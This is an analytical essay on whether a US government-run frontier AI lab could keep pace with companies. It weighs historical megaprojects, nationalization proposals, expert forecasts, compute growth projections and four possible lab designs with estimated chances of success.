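It is hard to prove that governments generally manage technology projects worse than companies do. The typical public IT project finishes on budget, and a fair comparison might shrink or even erase the gap in average overruns. But a government AI lab would be competing with the few companies that lead the field, and the record there is short and unfavorable. State-backed developers in Beijing and Abu Dhabi each came close to the frontier once, then fell behind. Neither sponsor spent nearly enough to keep up, so these cases predict little about a state lab with a budget as large as a leading company's, which nobody is known to have tried.

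Whether a frontier lab is more comparable to the Manhattan Project or to OCX and Trailblazer depends largely on whether building one decisive system would complete its work. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be so powerful that a lead of months could decide a war. If he is right, a lab has to succeed only once, and governments have managed that before. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" and expect advanced AI to be valuable in countless fields, with the advantage going to the country that applies it best. In that case, a lab would have to keep producing leading models, and neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project shows that a government can do that. So far, each leading model has soon been surpassed, which fits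 their view but doesn't rule out a decisive system later.

A government AI lab would avoid some of the usual causes of failure, because nobody has to write 800 pages of requirements for a language model and users can try a new version within minutes. It would still face others, including the limits on pay and yearly budget disputes that already constrain the Genesis Mission. It would also need a clear goal and government engineers able to overrule a supplier, the two conditions that best separated successes from failures among the 14 programs compared earlier. A lab told to beat China, cure diseases and protect jobs would not have a clear goal.

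The claim that priority wouldn't help is the weakest of the four. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed got scarce materials and quick decisions because they had top priority. But priority wasn't enough for Trailblazer, which had its director's support and extra money after September 11, or for the NHS program, which had the prime minister's support. Priority brings money and authority, which help only if someone in charge knows what to build.

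Governments can also be slow to make a program a priority. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive about $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

The pessimistic argument is therefore strong for a new lab built from scratch under ordinary government rules, but much weaker if the government buys, hires or takes over what companies have already built.

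### Arguments about power

Many people who want the government in charge of AI don't claim it would manage it well. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and calls its competence perhaps "the most important free variable." He wants one anyway because he thinks no chief executive should command such a weapon and no company can keep out Chinese spies. He expected the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a project under way by 2028. Its relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Lockheed Martin's.

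The columnist Spencer Ackerman wants to go further and nationalize the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), he pointed out that some AI researchers keep building a technology they believe could kill everyone. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he added that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He calls the issue "a sovereignty question," and if he is right, nationalization might be worthwhile even if the government manages the companies poorly.

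Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but confiscation would face serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. A president might use it to monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training without owning any AI company, though even this is legally contested.

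Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both full nationalization and partial government stakes, preferring broad taxes and general regulation. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, whereas officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which committed to a single programming language, supports his worry. But DARPA funded competing designs for parallel computers, which shows that a state can also pay for variety. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund a variety of approaches to AI because private money is concentrated on one family of models.

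The proposed program has seven aims: spreading AI through society, civilian applications, new research approaches, safety and security, data, energy, and diplomacy with China. These may all be worthwhile, but the program could copy Apollo's openness more easily than its clear goal. Together, the aims look more like the federal energy research of the 1970s, which also had several goals and no single test of success.

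In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. A government lab wouldn't solve this problem if the president simply replaced the chief executive. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has limits, since nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, improvable model to the public. She wants to give the government more time to deal with AI's threats.

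*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development with companies, selling shares to investors around the world, and having governments set the safety rules. A US-owned project would exclude almost 96 percent of the world's people from ownership. Bostrom estimates that it would distribute gains and influence more unequally than share ownership does. Its Gini coefficient would be 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything.

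Bostrom's plan avoids the problem of government management by keeping the companies that already work. Its weak point is that it depends on governments promising never to seize those companies, and a frightened government might break that promise. Bostrom suggests spreading data centers across several countries to make seizure harder, but this would also make the kind of security Aschenbrenner proposes harder to achieve.

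### Eleven forecasts

Some people think a government project is coming whether or not it is wise. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, had spent six months warning other technology executives that the government would nationalize their companies.

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants considered an AI system that would make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first such system, assuming it was built in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the model.

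The average answer was 34 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave ranges for how far better information might move them, and these averaged 11 to 61 percent. They divided the 34 percent as follows:

| Form of project | Chance | A doubt that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs in one consortium | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
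| One private contractor | 9% | The government won't want to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | There is little political support |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | Companies want to build the system anyway |

These figures reflect both whether the government will try and whether it will get there first, so the 4 percent for a government laboratory doesn't mean that a well-funded one would have only a 4 percent chance of success.

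Anderson-Samways and Delaney also showed participants data on 35 American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Weighting the categories equally implied a 59 percent chance of a government-led project. Most participants then raised their estimates slightly. They were probably right to be cautious, because this list, like the similar list above, includes only successes.

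### What a national project could buy

A government could buy a lot of computing. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered yearly budgets of $122 billion and $244 billion, which would match, as shares of the economy, the peak spending of the Manhattan Project and of NASA during Apollo. Assuming that computing per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, they estimated that three years at the higher budget would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

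A second method, based on projected chip supplies, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. That would take the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. Pooling the country's chips alone would gain about one year.

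They deliberately assumed ample money and political support, and they acknowledged that a huge run requires smaller experiments first, which take time. Their date is no longer realistic, because no such project had begun by late 2026. Few other governments could attempt it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

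Private spending is also catching up with these sums. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that rate quadrupled every year, it would pass $122 billion in about ten months and $244 billion in about 16. Growth that fast may well stop sooner, but a government that spent a year debating its budget could lose much of its financial advantage over a single company.

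### A target that keeps moving

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If this pace holds, the computing power sold each quarter will grow about a hundredfold (6.7 doublings) during a five-year program.

The pace may not hold. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes these estimates, says growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 and is now about 2.5-fold a year. It sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. The table shows how much quarterly sales would grow at the current pace and at half of it:

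| Time from approval to first model | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 102 times | 10 times |

Suppose a government orders chips equal to 10 percent of one quarter's sales, and the lab opens five years later. By then, the same order would equal 0.1 percent of a quarter's sales if sales keep growing at the current pace, or 1 percent if they grow at half that pace. GAO found that major weapon programs now take 12 years, and over that time sales would grow 256-fold even at the slower pace.

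Chip sales may understate how fast AI capacity is growing. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A sensible lab would buy or rent computing every year instead of ordering it all at the start, but its budget would then have to grow almost as fast as the industry's. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 30 percent more each year, a lab would have to spend 1.9 times as much every year as the year before to keep the same share. A lab that began with $10 billion a year would need about $260 billion five years later. Companies would have to increase their spending at the same rate to keep their share, and they may not be able to keep it up either. However, they can raise money from customers and investors within months,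 while a federal lab has to persuade Congress to provide it.

### Four designs, four forecasts

The forecasts below assume that a government spends about as much as a leading AI company. Success means that, five years after approval, the government can use a model no more than about six months behind the world's best. The percentages are rough judgments because no set of past cases is similar enough to calculate them from.

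| Design | Closest precedents | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| New agency with its own staff | Japan's Fifth Generation institute, Abu Dhabi's Falcon | 10% |
| Takeover of existing labs | US telephones in 1918, French electricity in the 1940s | 40% |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Los Alamos, MIT's Apollo software group | 30% |
| Fixed-price purchase | Commercial Crew, Pfizer's vaccine contract | 90% |

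A new agency would have to recruit researchers, obtain computing power and learn how to train models while its rivals kept advancing. Britain's AI Security Institute hired good people quickly, but only to test models. The agency might do better if it could pay market salaries and had several years of guaranteed funding, but few legislatures would grant both.

A government that took over a private AI lab would start with working models and the people who made them. The US government put telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in 1918 and returned them to private owners a year later, according to Fortune. The phones kept working, largely because the companies' own managers kept running them. That is mildly encouraging, but one year is too short to show whether the government could have kept improving the network.

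France kept control of its electricity industry after taking it over. Euronews (2026) describes an industry that had been split among about 200 generating companies, 100 transmission companies and 1,150 distributors, with two companies in Lyon competing with different kinds of current. Putting them under common control brought an obvious benefit that merging a few AI labs would not. Taking over an AI lab also carries a risk that taking over power lines does not, because the lab's employees can resign. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive.

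Schneier and Sanders propose that the government acquire the companies only after investors have abandoned them. Staff would then have fewer better offers elsewhere, so more might stay. But the companies would be running out of money, so the government would have to pay for their computing itself.

**A contractor-operated laboratory** could set pay outside the civil-service scale, and Los Alamos built the atomic bomb under the University of California's management. The 30 percent estimate is for a new laboratory. If an existing frontier company ran it with its own researchers, the chance might be closer to 50 percent. The government would still need enough engineers of its own to check the work, and it would depend heavily on one supplier unless it hired a second. The consortium that the workshop's participants favored would reduce that dependence but would require rivals to share their secrets.

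**A fixed-price purchase** is the safest choice because companies already build the product for other customers. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Sebastien Laye makes the related proposal that the government set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, and coordinate computing and security. He was "certain" that this would produce the workshop's tenfold accelerator within a year, but one vaccine program is far too little evidence for that confidence.

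Buying a model doesn't let a government decide whether anyone should train it, so this design doesn't address Ackerman's or Aschenbrenner's arguments. The seller can also restrict how the government uses the model, as the Pentagon found with Claude. A second supplier would reduce that risk. For a government that mainly wants to use good AI, other designs are unlikely to improve on a 90 percent chance of getting it.

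### What is different from past software programs

The record could mislead because a frontier lab differs from OCX and the Virtual Case File in several ways, the most important being that working labs already exist. If the government took one over and the staff stayed, it would have a working version to fall back on, as it did when it upgraded the old GPS software.

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, and it might let a small team at a government lab do work that once required hundreds of programmers. But OCX failed in testing and integration, years after Raytheon had finished writing the code. AI can help with testing too, but a private lab would have the same help, perhaps from a better model that it hadn't released. A government lab could also end up relying on a competitor's model to build its own.

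Much of a frontier lab's cost is computing, which governments know how to buy, as the US Energy Department's supercomputers show. The central research team can be small compared with Apollo's. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred people. Recruitment would be easier in that there are fewer people to hire, but each departure would do more harm.

These differences mostly help a takeover or a laboratory run by an existing company. A new agency would benefit somewhat from AI that writes code, but it would still lack experience training a frontier model.

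### Whether a slow lab would be a safe one

People worried about AI might welcome a slow government lab if it also slowed everyone else, since that would leave more time to make AI safe. If companies keep training models, the government lab will fall behind them and there will be no extra time. If the government stops private training or takes most of the chips, American progress will slow to the government's pace, though foreign labs can continue.

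A program that runs late isn't necessarily being careful. OCX was nearly a decade late, and its final tests still found cybersecurity defects. A lab that can't attract people who understand frontier models will struggle both to build them and to tell when one is dangerous.

Technical skill doesn't guarantee safety. NASA's engineers were good enough to reach the Moon, but they still filled a spacecraft with pure oxygen. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. She recommends that any such project set limits in advance at which training must stop, and that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. She also recommends that a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe.

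Governments can build good warning systems. In 1959 the United States created a channel for urgent intelligence, and within a year the average time for such news to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Governments are worse at stopping programs, as the Clinch River reactor showed, and an AI project racing China would face much stronger pressure to continue than the reactor did.

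Security is probably the best safety argument for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't check this claim, but protecting a model from a determined state may well require help that only another state can give. Secrecy can still fail, as it did when Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A government can also provide guards, vetting and intelligence to a private lab without running it.

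Hastings-Woodhouse also wants technical staff to have a formal way to object to dangerous decisions anonymously, through a representative. Critics of the NHS program and Trailblazer were treated very differently, and an engineer who noticed something alarming in a secret AI lab would probably know what happened to them.
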